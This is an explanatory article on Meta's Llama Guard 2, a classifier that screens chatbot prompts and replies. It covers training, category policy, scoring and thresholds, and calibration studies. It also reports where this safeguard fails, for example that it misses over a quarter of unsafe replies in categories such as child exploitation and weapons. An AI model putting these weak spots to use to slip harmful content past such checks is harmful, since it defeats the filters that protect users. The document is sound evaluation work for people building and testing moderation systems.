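# Llama Guard 2: Meta's Llama 3–based classifier for unsafe prompts and responses

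## What Llama Guard 2 is and how it differs from the first Llama Guard

Llama Guard 2 is an 8-billion-parameter language model that labels a user's message or a chatbot's reply as "safe" or "unsafe". If the label is "unsafe", it also lists which of 11 categories of harmful content it found. Meta released it alongside its Llama 3 models on 18 April 2024 (Meta, 2024, *Our responsible approach to Meta AI and Meta Llama 3*). Meta had released the first Llama Guard in December 2023, and has released two more generations since Llama Guard 2.

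Llama Guard 2 is a guard model, a program separate from the chatbot that checks the text going in or coming out. The application can decline a flagged message before the chatbot writes anything, or withhold a flagged reply. Meta offers Llama Guard 2 as an extra layer on top of any safety training the chatbot has had.

Prompt classification means judging what the user wrote, and response classification means judging what the chatbot wrote, with the user's prompt in view. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) distinguished the two tasks in *Llama Guard*, the paper on the first version, because users mostly ask for information and help, while chatbots mostly supply it. A harmless question can get a harmful answer. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests going to the zoo and stealing one. When a user asks for help with a crime and the chatbot refuses,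 only the prompt is harmful. A single verdict on the whole exchange would not show whether the user or the chatbot was at fault.

Older moderation tools, such as Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service, did not separate prompts from responses. Inan and colleagues also objected that each tool enforced one fixed policy (the written rules that define what is unsafe), that developers could not retrain the tools because they could reach them only over the internet, and that the underlying models were small. Meta built the first Llama Guard to address these problems, and Llama Guard 2 keeps its basic design.

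### What the accuracy figures mean

Nearly all claims about guard models rely on a few measures. To illustrate these measures, suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 messages, 100 of them unsafe and 900 safe. A guard model flags 80 of the unsafe messages and 45 of the safe ones.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of unsafe messages that the model flags | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |
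| False negative rate | Share of unsafe messages that the model passes as safe | 20 / 100 = 0.20 |
| Precision | Share of flagged messages that are really unsafe | 80 / 125 = 0.64 |
| False positive rate | Share of safe messages that the model flags | 45 / 900 = 0.05 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71 |

These are the standard definitions, and *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for guard models, uses them too. It warns against judging a model by precision alone, because a model can reach high precision by flagging only a few obvious cases and letting the rest through.

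Precision and F1 also depend on how common unsafe messages are in the test. In the example, more than a third of the flags are wrong despite a false positive rate of only 0.05, because there are so many safe messages. On 500 unsafe and 500 safe messages, the same guard model with the same recall and false positive rate would flag 400 unsafe and 25 safe ones. Precision would rise to 0.94 and F1 to 0.86, even though the model is no better. Many test sets contain a far larger share of unsafe material than a real chatbot sees, so precision measured on them will usually be higher than in real use.

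All five measures assume a fixed threshold, the score above which an item counts as unsafe. If the threshold in the first example were lowered until the model flagged 95 of the unsafe messages, it might also flag 300 safe ones, which would raise recall to 0.95 and reduce precision to 0.24. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under that curve is the AUPRC. A perfect classifier scores 1, while one that assigns scores at random scores near the share of unsafe items in the data, 0.10 here. Inan and colleagues made AUPRC their main measure because it helps developers choose a threshold to suit their application. They could not compute it for GPT-4 because, in their set-up, it returned a verdict without a probability.

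### How Meta built the first Llama Guard

Inan and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B, the smallest of the three Llama 2 models, mainly because a small model costs less to run. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrow task) to read a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, then answer in a fixed format.

The conversations came from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to study harmful requests. Inan and colleagues kept only the first human message of each conversation. One of Meta's internal Llama models then wrote new replies, some cooperating and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team (staff who probe models for unsafe behaviour) gave each prompt-response pair four labels: safe or unsafe for the prompt, safe or unsafe for the response, and a category for each.

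The resulting dataset had 13,997 prompt-response pairs, which is small for this kind of work. Inan and colleagues split them at random, three quarters for training and one quarter for testing. They trained the model for 500 steps, about one pass through the training data, on a single machine with eight GPUs.

The unsafe prompts are also unevenly distributed across the six categories. Criminal Planning, which covers crimes that fit no other category, has 3,915 of the 6,769. Guns & Illegal Weapons has 166, and Suicide & Self-Harm has 89, of which perhaps 67 went into training. The other three categories are Violence & Hate, Sexual Content, and Regulated or Controlled Substances.

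The cleverest part of the recipe deals with the policy. Meta wanted developers to be able to switch categories off by leaving them out of the list, and a model trained on one unchanging list would have no reason to read it. It could memorise what Meta considers unsafe and ignore the text in front of it. Inan and colleagues countered this by altering the training examples in three ways. Take a conversation that violates Criminal Planning and nothing else:

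- They removed a random number of categories that the conversation does not violate, such as Sexual Content. The correct answer stays "unsafe".
- They removed every category that the conversation does violate, here Criminal Planning, and changed the correct answer to "safe".
- They shuffled the category numbers from one example to the next, so that the model could not learn that a given number always stands for the same offence.

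After this training, the verdict should depend on the list that the developer supplies, so the same conversation can be unsafe under one list and safe under another. But deleting categories only teaches the model to disregard whatever is missing from the list. The wording of the remaining categories stays the same, so the model gets no practice with changed definitions. Inan and colleagues found that the model could adapt to some extent to another organisation's rules, but on OpenAI's moderation dataset, using OpenAI's own categories raised AUPRC only from 0.837 to 0.847. Adding a few worked examples per category raised it to 0.872.

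### The MLCommons taxonomy

Meta created the first Llama Guard's six categories. Inan and colleagues called them a sample taxonomy and noted that no standard existed. The lack of a standard made guard models hard to compare, because each did best on tests that shared its rules.

In April 2024, MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers known for its benchmarks of computing speed, published a hazard taxonomy that could serve as a standard. The taxonomy, described in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), lists 13 categories of unsafe content. Each hazard had to involve something that countries widely treat as a crime, or pose a heightened risk to society or to individuals. The group spent ten weeks on the list, interviewed 12 experts from civil society and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies.

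Version 0.5 included tests for only seven of the 13 categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and hate. It left tests for specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content to a later version. Vidgen and colleagues said v0.5 was a proof of concept and that nobody should use it to judge whether a real system is safe.

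Brian Fuller and Davide Testuggine, both of Meta, co-wrote the first Llama Guard paper and the MLCommons paper. When Meta aligned Llama Guard 2 with the MLCommons taxonomy, it was adopting a standard that its own staff had helped write. This is normal in standards bodies, but it means the taxonomy is not an independent measure of Meta's product.

MLCommons also used the first Llama Guard to grade responses in its benchmark. The benchmark sent 43,090 prompts to each of 13 chat models and collected 560,170 responses, too many for people to read. The first Llama Guard flagged 27,045 of them, or 4.8%, as unsafe.

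To check how reliable these verdicts were, Vidgen and colleagues had three trained annotators label 1,320 responses and took the majority view. The stratified sample contained 660 flagged responses, with at most ten from any combination of chat model and hazard category, and 660 unflagged ones chosen to match.

| Verdict of the first Llama Guard | Annotators: unsafe | Annotators: not unsafe | Total |
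|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 358 | 302 | 660 |
| Not unsafe | 88 | 572 | 660 |

The classifier agreed with the annotators 70.4% of the time. Of the 660 responses it flagged, it was right about 358, a precision of 0.54.

Flagged responses make up half of this sample but under 5% of the full set, so the 70.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. Vidgen and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the two halves and got an accuracy of 85.6%, although the calculation from their own figures gives 85.1%. They concluded that the classifier was accurate enough for v0.5.

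Even after the correction, accuracy is a poor measure here because most of the responses are safe. By the same arithmetic, a grader that never flagged anything would be right 84.7% of the time. If 88 in every 660 unflagged responses were unsafe across the full set, the first Llama Guard caught about 14,700 unsafe responses and missed about 71,100, a recall of roughly 0.17. This last estimate is very rough because the sample doesn't match the benchmark's mix of prompts. Hate prompts, for example, made up 63% of the benchmark but supplied only 130 of the 660 flagged responses in the sample, and the unflagged half has the same skew.

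Some of the errors probably arose because the annotators followed MLCommons' guidelines, while the first Llama Guard was trained on Meta's six categories. Vidgen and colleagues did not separate these errors from ordinary classification mistakes, so it is unclear how many would disappear if the classifier and the annotators used the same policy.

### What changed in version 2

Llama Guard 2 brings the two policies much closer together. Meta's Llama Team wrote a model card for it, a short technical summary that accompanies a release. The card, which the repository *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF* reproduces in full, describes three main changes.

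The first difference is the base model, which is now Llama 3 8B. Meta trained Llama 3 on a dataset seven times larger than the one for Llama 2. Fine-tuning on a few thousand conversations adds little general knowledge, so whether the classifier recognises the name of a nerve agent or a slang term for a drug depends largely on what the base model had already learned.

The Llama Team also obtained new labels for the first Llama Guard's training set, using the MLCommons-based categories. They seem to have added more training data, since they mention "additional Llama 3 safety data" when they describe their test set.

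Unlike the first Llama Guard, Llama Guard 2 was trained partly on what the Llama Team calls hard samples. To make them, the team took an existing training example and asked Llama 2 70B, a much larger model, to rewrite the policy description so that the label would flip. Suppose a chatbot explains how to pick a lock, and the example is labeled "safe". The larger model might write a policy that forbids instructions for opening locks without a key, which would change the correct label to "unsafe". Because the conversation is the same in both versions, the classifier can only determine the right label from the wording of the policy.

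This addresses a gap in the first version's training, where categories could be removed but their meanings never changed. It is less clear how much it helped. In May 2024, celmore25, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, described testing a policy that barred any discussion of JP Morgan's competitors in a post titled *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*. When the user in the test conversation asked about Goldman Sachs, the classifier still returned "safe". Meta's account replied that the synthetic training data had improved adaptation to other content-moderation policies, but that categories far from ordinary moderation could still work poorly. A developer with unusual rules will probably need to fine-tune the model, or at least spell the rules out in detail.

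The difference most users will see is the list of categories. The Llama Team gives no mapping from the old list to the new one, so the table below is based on the definitions in the two documents, and the overlaps are approximate.

| First Llama Guard | Closest categories in Llama Guard 2 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Violence & Hate | Violent Crimes; Hate | Split in two. Threats now count as Non-Violent Crimes |
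| Sexual Content | Sexual Content; Child Sexual Exploitation; Sex-Related Crimes | Erotica, the abuse of children and crimes such as sexual assault are now separate |
| Guns & Illegal Weapons | Indiscriminate Weapons; Non-Violent Crimes | Chemical and biological weapons have their own category. Unlicensed firearms count as Non-Violent Crimes |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | Non-Violent Crimes | Drugs no longer have their own category |
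| Suicide & Self-Harm | Suicide & Self-Harm | Now includes disordered eating. The rule about health resources is gone |
| Criminal Planning | Non-Violent Crimes; Violent Crimes; Sex-Related Crimes | Theft and arson are non-violent, kidnapping is violent |
| No counterpart | Specialized Advice; Privacy; Intellectual Property | New |

Statistics kept by category are no longer continuous after an upgrade from the first Llama Guard. For example, the first version gave drug-related requests their own category, but Llama Guard 2 groups them with fraud, vandalism and hacking under Non-Violent Crimes, so a rise in these requests no longer shows up separately.

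The self-harm policy changed in a way the table row doesn't show. Under the first Llama Guard's policy, if a user hinted at an intention to self-harm, any reply without links to health resources was a violation, even an entirely supportive one. The new definition covers only replies that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm, so the policy as written now treats a supportive reply without those links as safe.

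The new definitions are based on the MLCommons taxonomy, but they don't match it exactly either. Vidgen and colleagues include age and pregnancy among the characteristics protected by their hate category, but the Llama Team does not. MLCommons excludes disordered eating that causes no serious harm, while the Llama Team makes no such exception. Meta's own material also differs slightly. Its developer documentation, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, lists Sex-Related Crimes as "Sex Crimes" and includes negative stereotypes in the hate category.

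Llama Guard 2 does not cover two of the 13 MLCommons categories, elections and defamation. The Llama Team says that judging them requires current factual information and a way to check whether a statement is true. For example, a reply that gives the wrong closing time for a polling station is harmful, but the text alone doesn't show that the time is wrong. The team recommends pairing the classifier with other tools for these categories, such as a system that looks up facts in a database.

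The argument is sound, but it also applies to some of the categories that Meta kept. Whether a passage infringes copyright or a home address is already public also depends on facts outside the conversation. Meta's view also changed quickly, since within months it trained the next version, Llama Guard 3, on all 13 categories.

At the time, MLCommons had no tests for four of the 11 categories that Llama Guard 2 covers: Specialized Advice, Privacy, Intellectual Property and Sexual Content. The new standard named these four categories but included no public prompts that outsiders could use to check the classifier on them.

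### What Meta did not publish

Llama Guard 2 is the better model, but Meta documented it less well. Inan and colleagues gave the size of their dataset, its breakdown by category and the main training settings. The model card for Llama Guard 2 includes none of these. When Wu and colleagues compiled the training-set sizes of 18 guard models in 2026, they listed 13,997 for the first Llama Guard and a dash for Llama Guard 2. The Llama Team also do not say how many hard samples they used, whether people or a model did the relabelling, or whether they started from the pretrained or the chat-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. Meta has not released the training data for either version.

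There appears to be no separate paper on Llama Guard 2 that would fill these gaps. The Llama Team asks users to cite the model card. Meta's technical report on Llama 3, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), came out three months later and also cites the card for Llama Guard 2. Researchers often cite Inan and colleagues for the whole Llama Guard series, as Wu and colleagues do. That paper describes only the first version, so readers who see the citation need to check which version the experiment used.

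The missing details make it hard to explain why version 2 does better. *R-Judge* (2024), a benchmark that tests whether models notice safety risks in the behaviour of AI agents, found that version 2 outperformed the first Llama Guard and speculates that the larger number of harm categories is the likely cause. That is plausible, but Meta changed the base model, the labels and the training examples all at once, and the model card reports no experiment that varies only one of them, so the gain could just as well come mostly from Llama 3.

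## Running the classifier and reading its score

To run Llama Guard 2, a developer sends it one block of text and reads back a few words. The model card, which *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF* reproduces, uses a harmless exchange as its example. A user has forgotten how to kill a process in Linux, and the chatbot explains that the kill command followed by the process ID will do it. To check that reply with the template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the developer supplies four things in this order:

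1. A task line, which asks for a check of "Agent" messages, meaning the chatbot's. To check what the user wrote, the developer puts "User" here instead.
2. The list of unsafe categories, numbered S1 to S11. Meta offers a version with names only and one with full descriptions.
3. The conversation, here the question and the reply. For a check of the user's message, the developer must leave the chatbot's reply out.
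4. The output instruction. It asks for a verdict on only the last message from the chosen side, with "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second.

Llama Guard 2 outputs "safe". If the reply had explained how to hack into someone else's server, the correct output would have been "unsafe" followed by S2, the code for Non-Violent Crimes.

Small mistakes in this format can change the verdict. In *Given example code results in S1*, Hugging Face user MarktHart reported that the Linux example returned S1, the code for Violent Crimes. Meta traced the error to the way the Hugging Face example built the prompt, and Hugging Face's team fixed it on 19 April 2024, a day after the model's release. MarktHart had also got the correct answer by switching to a different number format, so the faulty prompt had apparently left the verdict so close to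 the boundary between safe and unsafe that rounding could change it. The Linux example is a good first test of any new installation.

### Checking prompts, responses or both

Each check is a separate run of the model. Replicate's hosting page, *meta llama guard 2 8b*, lists a typical time of under a second on an Nvidia L40S graphics card. Checking both the prompt and the response doubles the computing, but it doesn't necessarily double the wait, because the prompt check can run while the chatbot writes its response.

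Checking only the prompt takes the least compute, since it can stop a bad request before the chatbot generates a reply. But it can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent question, and it blocks some requests that the chatbot would have refused anyway. A response check catches harm in the reply, however the user worded the request. However, the application has to hold each reply until the check finishes, and the compute used to generate blocked replies is wasted.

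Checking both the prompt and the response catches the most unsafe content, but it also produces more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 4% of harmless messages, the pair will block between 4% and 8% of harmless exchanges, depending on how often both checks wrongly flag the same exchange.

### The score behind the verdict

The classifier's one-word verdict has a probability behind it. Before a language model writes each token (a word or word fragment), it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. Meta takes the probability that the first output token is "unsafe" and treats the item as unsafe if that probability is above 0.5.

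Suppose the logit is 1.2 for "safe" and 2.0 for "unsafe", and no other token has a realistic chance. Then:

P(unsafe) = e^2.0 / (e^1.2 + e^2.0) = 7.39 / (3.32 + 7.39) = 0.69

Developers who think the model is overconfident can divide both logits by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. In this example, a temperature of 2 reduces the logits from 1.2 and 2.0 to 0.6 and 1.0, which lowers the probability of "unsafe" from 0.69 to 0.60. The verdict remains "unsafe" at Meta's threshold of 0.5 but changes to "safe" at a threshold of 0.65.

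Temperature never changes the order of the scores, so a threshold of 0.65 after the division selects the same items as a threshold of about 0.78 before it. An application that only blocks or allows can therefore get the same result by moving the threshold. Temperature matters when somebody uses the score as a probability, for example to decide which cases a human should review.

In the thread *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, ctdfuji asked for code, and another user posted some that prints the probability of each token the model writes. For the Linux example, it printed "safe" with a probability of 0.9998, so the unsafe score is at most 0.0002. A later snippet in the thread looks up "unsafe" as token 39527, but the earlier output shows 39257. Anyone who copies the snippet will get the probability of an unrelated token, so it is safer to get the number from the tokenizer,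 the program that splits text into tokens.

The same code also shows probabilities for the category codes. When a user said they were feeling low and the chatbot told them to go to a bar and get wasted, the model wrote "unsafe" with a probability of 0.97 and then S2, but the digit 2 had a probability of only 0.73. The category was less certain than the verdict here, though one example doesn't prove much. To get a separate score for each category, developers can use a method that Inan and colleagues describe for the first Llama Guard, which runs the check once per category, or 11 times for 11 categories, with only that category in the list.

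### Changing the policy

The category list is ordinary text, so the quickest way to change the policy is to edit the list. In the thread *How to use a custom taxonomy?*, stevenxu124 asked for samples, and Meta's account replied that developers should change the list in the template and describe each guideline in detail.

Deleting a category is the safest edit, because Meta trained the first Llama Guard on lists with categories missing and built Llama Guard 2 on the same training set. A medical information service will probably want to drop Specialized Advice, because that category forbids much of what the service does.

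Using new categories is harder. The best evidence comes from tests of the first Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation data. Giving the model OpenAI's categories improved its results only a little, and adding worked examples improved them more. It beat OpenAI's own moderation service, which scored an AUPRC of 0.856, only with the examples. Inan and colleagues used two to four examples per category, including safe ones that look unsafe. With 11 categories, the model would have to read 22 to 44 examples on every check. Llama Guard 2 may not gain by the same amounts.

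For Llama Guard 2 itself there is the bank example that celmore25 posted, in which a policy against discussing JP Morgan's competitors failed to catch a question about Goldman Sachs. Meta's reply included the scores:

| What the classifier had to go on | Unsafe score |
|---|---|
| The original one-sentence rule | 0.020 |
| A fuller rule that names Goldman Sachs and other competitors | 0.148 |
| Added context stating that the conversation breaks the rule | 0.202 |

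In the last row, the score is still far below 0.5 even though the added text almost states the answer. Meta suggested choosing a different threshold, but a threshold of 0.2 would apply to every other category in the list too. A developer who needs such a rule could check it in a separate run, with only that category in the list and a threshold of its own.

A developer can instead fine-tune the model, which requires labelled examples and a private copy to train and host, but avoids having to fit the whole policy into a description. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned the first Llama Guard on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages labelled for toxicity. With 20% of the training data, it did about as well as plain Llama 2 7B did with all of it, so a model already trained on one safety policy seems to need less data to adapt to another. Meta has also fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the BeaverTails dataset,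 which raised its F1 there along with its false positive rate.

Editing the prompt makes sense for removing or clarifying categories, and for rules that change often. Fine-tuning is probably better when the rules are stable and unlike ordinary content moderation. Both will shift the scores, so a threshold chosen before the change may no longer be suitable.

### How well the scores match reality

If a classifier is well calibrated, its verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested this for nine guard models on 12 public datasets. Confidence here is the probability of whichever label the model chose, so an unsafe score of 0.1 counts as a confidence of 0.9 in "safe".

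Their measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the verdicts into 15 bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of verdicts in bin m, N is the total number of verdicts, acc is the share of the bin's verdicts that were right, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose 60 of 100 verdicts fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the other 40 fall in a bin where both are 0.70. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

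Llama Guard 2's average was 22.9% on prompts and 23.2% on responses. Liu and colleagues regard anything above 10% as poor. None of the nine models averaged below that, but Llama Guard 2 ranked fifth of six on prompts and sixth of nine on responses. The table gives its results on 11 of the 12 datasets, along with two attempts at correcting the scores. It omits the twelfth dataset, which consists of jailbreaks.

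| Dataset | Share unsafe | ECE as released | With temperature scaling | With contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | | | | |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 13.7% | 13.2% | 39.4% |
| ToxicChat | 13% | 15.9% | 15.8% | 22.8% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 26.5% | 26.0% | 15.0% |
| Aegis | 65% | 34.7% | 33.6% | 18.8% |
| XSTest | 44% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 13.7% |
| HarmBench | 100% | 30.3% | 29.4% | 14.8% |
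| WildGuardMix | 44% | 26.8% | 26.0% | 15.3% |
| Average | | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| **Responses** | | | | |
| BeaverTails | 55% | 29.9% | 29.8% | 24.3% |
| SafeRLHF | 50% | 25.2% | 24.5% | 28.9% |
| HarmBench | 45% | 24.9% | 14.1% | 34.8% |
| WildGuardMix | 17% | 12.8% | 13.6% | 32.8% |
| Average | | 23.2% | 20.5% | 30.2% |

Some of this error comes from differences in policy. Llama Guard 2 does worst on Aegis and BeaverTails. Aegis counts profanity as unsafe, and BeaverTails has a category for behaviour that is unethical but not violent. Meta's 11 categories include neither, so a confident "safe" for a swear word is scored as a confident mistake even though it follows Meta's policy.

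Liu and colleagues describe Llama Guard 2 as overconfident, mostly in predicting "safe". On every dataset with both safe and unsafe items, its false negative rate was higher than its false positive rate. On ToxicChat, it missed 62.7% of the toxic messages and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the non-toxic ones. So for many applications, the threshold should probably be lower than 0.5.

I would not lean too hard on the word "overconfident", though.

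On SimpleSafetyTests, where all 100 prompts are harmful, Liu and colleagues report a miss rate of 8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 26.5%. Overconfidence alone can't push the ECE above the share of wrong verdicts, because confidence can't exceed 100%. So either many correct verdicts had low confidence, or the two figures come from different set-ups.

Temperature scaling helped only a little. Liu and colleagues chose the temperature that worked best on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to every dataset. All of the improvement in the response average comes from HarmBench, because the changes on the other three datasets cancel out. A temperature fitted on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's own training data did much better on that dataset, cutting the ECE from 26.8% to 19.9% on prompts and from 12.8% to 9.8% on responses.

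Hu (2026) reports similar evidence for general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag*. Fitting one temperature per model on half of the test items cut the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It measures the probabilities the model assigns when the prompt is blank, then divides every score by them. Llama Guard 2 gave "safe" a probability of 98.9% on a blank prompt, so the correction in effect lowers the threshold for calling a prompt unsafe from 0.5 to 0.011. This explains why, in the table, the method helps most on datasets full of harmful prompts and makes results worse on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, where most messages are safe. Real traffic looks more like those two datasets. A third method, batch calibration, made the averages slightly worse, at 24.1% and 23.6%.

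### When the prompt sways the verdict on the response

Liu and colleagues also tested whether response classification judges the response itself. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced every reply with a single space. A blank reply can't be harmful, so the prompt should make no difference. Llama Guard 2's average probability of "safe" was 63.0% after safe prompts and 21.5% after unsafe ones.

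A blank reply is an unusual input, and a real refusal gives the classifier more information. On WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the safe responses. Still, developers who use it to check responses should include refusals of harmful requests in their own tests, because this bias would do harm in those cases.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, blame the way developers train guard models. The training rewards the model for predicting one word, "safe" or "unsafe", so the model can learn to rely on any clue that predicts the word, including one in the prompt. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of the response and tests whether it reconstructs them better when it assumes the response is safe or when it assumes the response is unsafe. Only the words of the response count towards the score. LLaDA-Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) was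 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, a newer guard model of the usual kind. Liu and colleagues used different test sets, so these figures don't show how far ahead of Llama Guard 2 either model is.

Other recent work keeps the usual design and changes the training. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to score paraphrases consistently, and cut the ECE of Llama Guard 3 models on BeaverTails by 35–40%. *ProbGuard* (2026) trained a model to estimate the risk itself. Developers would have to retrain Llama Guard 2 to benefit from either method.

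Llama Guard 2 also works better on some chatbots' replies than on others. On HarmBench's jailbreak set, its ECE was 59.6% for prompts and 24.4% for responses, which favors checking responses. But when Liu and colleagues split the responses by the chatbot that wrote them, F1 ranged from 70.0% for OpenChat to 88.9% for Qwen, and ECE from 5.8% for Qwen to 39.4% for Zephyr. They suspect that the Llama Guard models learned from too narrow a range of chatbots, since Meta used replies from its own Llama models. However, F1 on replies from Llama 2 was 71.4%, the second lowest of the ten, which doesn't fit that explanation well. Each group contains only 33 to 69 replies, so some of the spread is surely due to chance.

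### Setting a threshold

Meta's threshold of 0.5 is a starting point. The right threshold depends on the policy, the users and the chatbot, so developers can't determine it for a particular application from public datasets. They can choose a better one by labeling a sample of the application's own traffic under its own policy, recording the scores, and picking the threshold that gives a tolerable false positive rate and enough recall. Prompts and responses need separate thresholds, which should be checked again when the chatbot, category text or template changes.

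The main difficulty is that harmful messages are rare. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 messages contains about ten harmful ones, which is too few to estimate recall. Labelling extra higher-scoring messages helps, as long as the developer corrects for the oversampling and still labels some low-scoring messages, since the harmful messages that the classifier misses are among them.

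A low ECE is no substitute for this. In Hu's tests of general-purpose models, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five ranked models but missed 54% of the harmful items. Hu also found that sending the least confident verdicts to human reviewers lowered the error rate on the remaining verdicts for every model, though by very different amounts. An application with reviewers can therefore use two thresholds, blocking content that scores above the upper one, allowing content that scores below the lower one, and sending anything in between to a reviewer.

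## Meta's accuracy figures and what they show

Meta's Llama Team compared Llama Guard 2 with its predecessor, GPT-4 and three moderation services on a private test set. The model card, which *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF* reproduces, gives these results at the default threshold of 0.5:

| System | F1 | AUPRC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.915 | 0.974 | 0.040 |
| First Llama Guard | 0.665 | 0.854 | 0.027 |
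| GPT-4 | 0.796 | not available | 0.151 |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.519 | not available | 0.245 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.347 | 0.669 | 0.030 |
| Perspective | 0.265 | 0.586 | 0.046 |

Llama Guard 2 has the best F1 and AUPRC. The first Llama Guard and OpenAI's service raise fewer false alarms, but they miss far more unsafe content.

The Llama Team do not report recall. You can calculate it from F1, the false positive rate and the share of the test set that is unsafe, but they do not report that share either. For any share between 30% and 50%, Llama Guard 2's recall would be between 0.88 and 0.92, and the first Llama Guard's would be just above 0.5.

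### Why the comparison is uneven

The test set follows Llama Guard 2's own policy. The Llama Team built it from the first Llama Guard's validation data and held-out samples of Llama 3 safety data, so the test items probably resemble the training items. They call it a validation set in one place and a test set in another. If they also used it to choose between candidate versions, the reported scores will be slightly too high.

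Meta did not train the first Llama Guard on several of the categories in this test. One of them is Privacy, which covers cases such as a chatbot giving out somebody's bank details, where the correct label is "unsafe". In a note under the table, the Llama Team attribute the older model's low score to these missing categories.

The threshold also affects the F1 comparison. The gap between the two versions is 0.25 in F1 but only 0.12 in AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The older model ranks unsafe items above safe ones better than you would expect from its F1, and a lower threshold would probably have caught some of the unsafe items it missed.

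The moderation services use their own policies. Perspective, for example, scores toxicity, so it is not designed to flag a polite explanation of how to launder money. GPT-4 is a fairer comparison because its prompt can include a policy, but it was not trained on Meta's labels, and the Llama Team do not describe the prompt they used. The table is good evidence that Llama Guard 2 learned Meta's rules, but much weaker evidence of how these systems would rank under a different policy.

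### Misses by category

The Llama Team also break down the errors in response classification by category:

| Category | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Violent Crimes | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Privacy | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Non-Violent Crimes | 8.2% | 0.9% |
| Intellectual Property | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| Hate | 19.0% | 0.5% |
| Specialized Advice | 19.2% | 0.9% |
| Sexual Content | 22.9% | 0.4% |
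| Indiscriminate Weapons | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| Child Exploitation | 26.7% | 0.0% |
| Sex Crimes | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| Self-Harm | 27.7% | 0.2% |

Llama Guard 2 misses more than a quarter of the unsafe replies in four categories, including child exploitation and weapons of mass destruction, where a miss could do the most damage.

The scoring behind these figures is also lenient. The Llama Team take all the replies that belong to a category and count a miss only if the overall verdict is "safe". If a reply encourages self-harm and the classifier returns "unsafe" with the code for Violent Crimes, that counts as a success. This is reasonable for an application that only blocks unsafe replies. But an application that sends self-harm cases to a counsellor also needs the right category, and the model card has no figures for that. The figures may also be too high for developers who delete categories, since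 some of the unsafe replies may have been caught under a category they removed.

The unweighted average of the 11 miss rates is 18%, while the main table implies an overall miss rate of about 8% to 12%. If both tables cover similar items, most of the unsafe material in the test must belong to categories the classifier handles well. A mental health service, whose unsafe traffic might be mostly about self-harm, should expect recall closer to 72% than to 90%.

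Scarce training data may explain some of the weak categories, since the first Llama Guard's dataset had few unsafe prompts about self-harm or weapons. But Privacy and Intellectual Property were new in version 2 and are among the best results, so scarce data can't be the only cause. The Llama Team do not give the number of test items per category. For example, eight misses out of 30 would produce the 26.7% miss rate for child exploitation, and with so few items the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%.

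The false positive rates in the table add up to 4.2%, close to the overall 4.0%, so each category's rate seems to count only the false positives assigned to that category. If so, Specialized Advice accounts for about a fifth of all false positives, which is another reason for a medical or financial service to drop that category.

### Results on public datasets

The Llama Team also tested the classifier on three public datasets whose policies differ from its own. One of them, XSTest, mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. The table below includes MDJudge, another guard model, and each cell gives the F1 score followed by the false positive rate.

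| System | BeaverTails-30k | OpenAI Moderation data | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.736 / 0.059 | 0.807 / 0.060 | 0.884 / 0.084 |
| First Llama Guard | 0.599 / 0.035 | 0.737 / 0.079 | 0.737 / 0.079 |
| GPT-4 | 0.802 / 0.256 | 0.842 / 0.092 | 0.895 / 0.128 |
| MDJudge | 0.849 / 0.098 | 0.768 / 0.212 | 0.856 / 0.172 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.284 / 0.056 | 0.788 / 0.156 | 0.576 / 0.040 |

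GPT-4 has both a higher F1 and a higher false positive rate than Llama Guard 2 in all three comparisons. The Llama Team still says Llama Guard 2 has a "superior tradeoff" between the two measures. Whether that is right depends on how much a missed harmful message matters compared with a false alarm.

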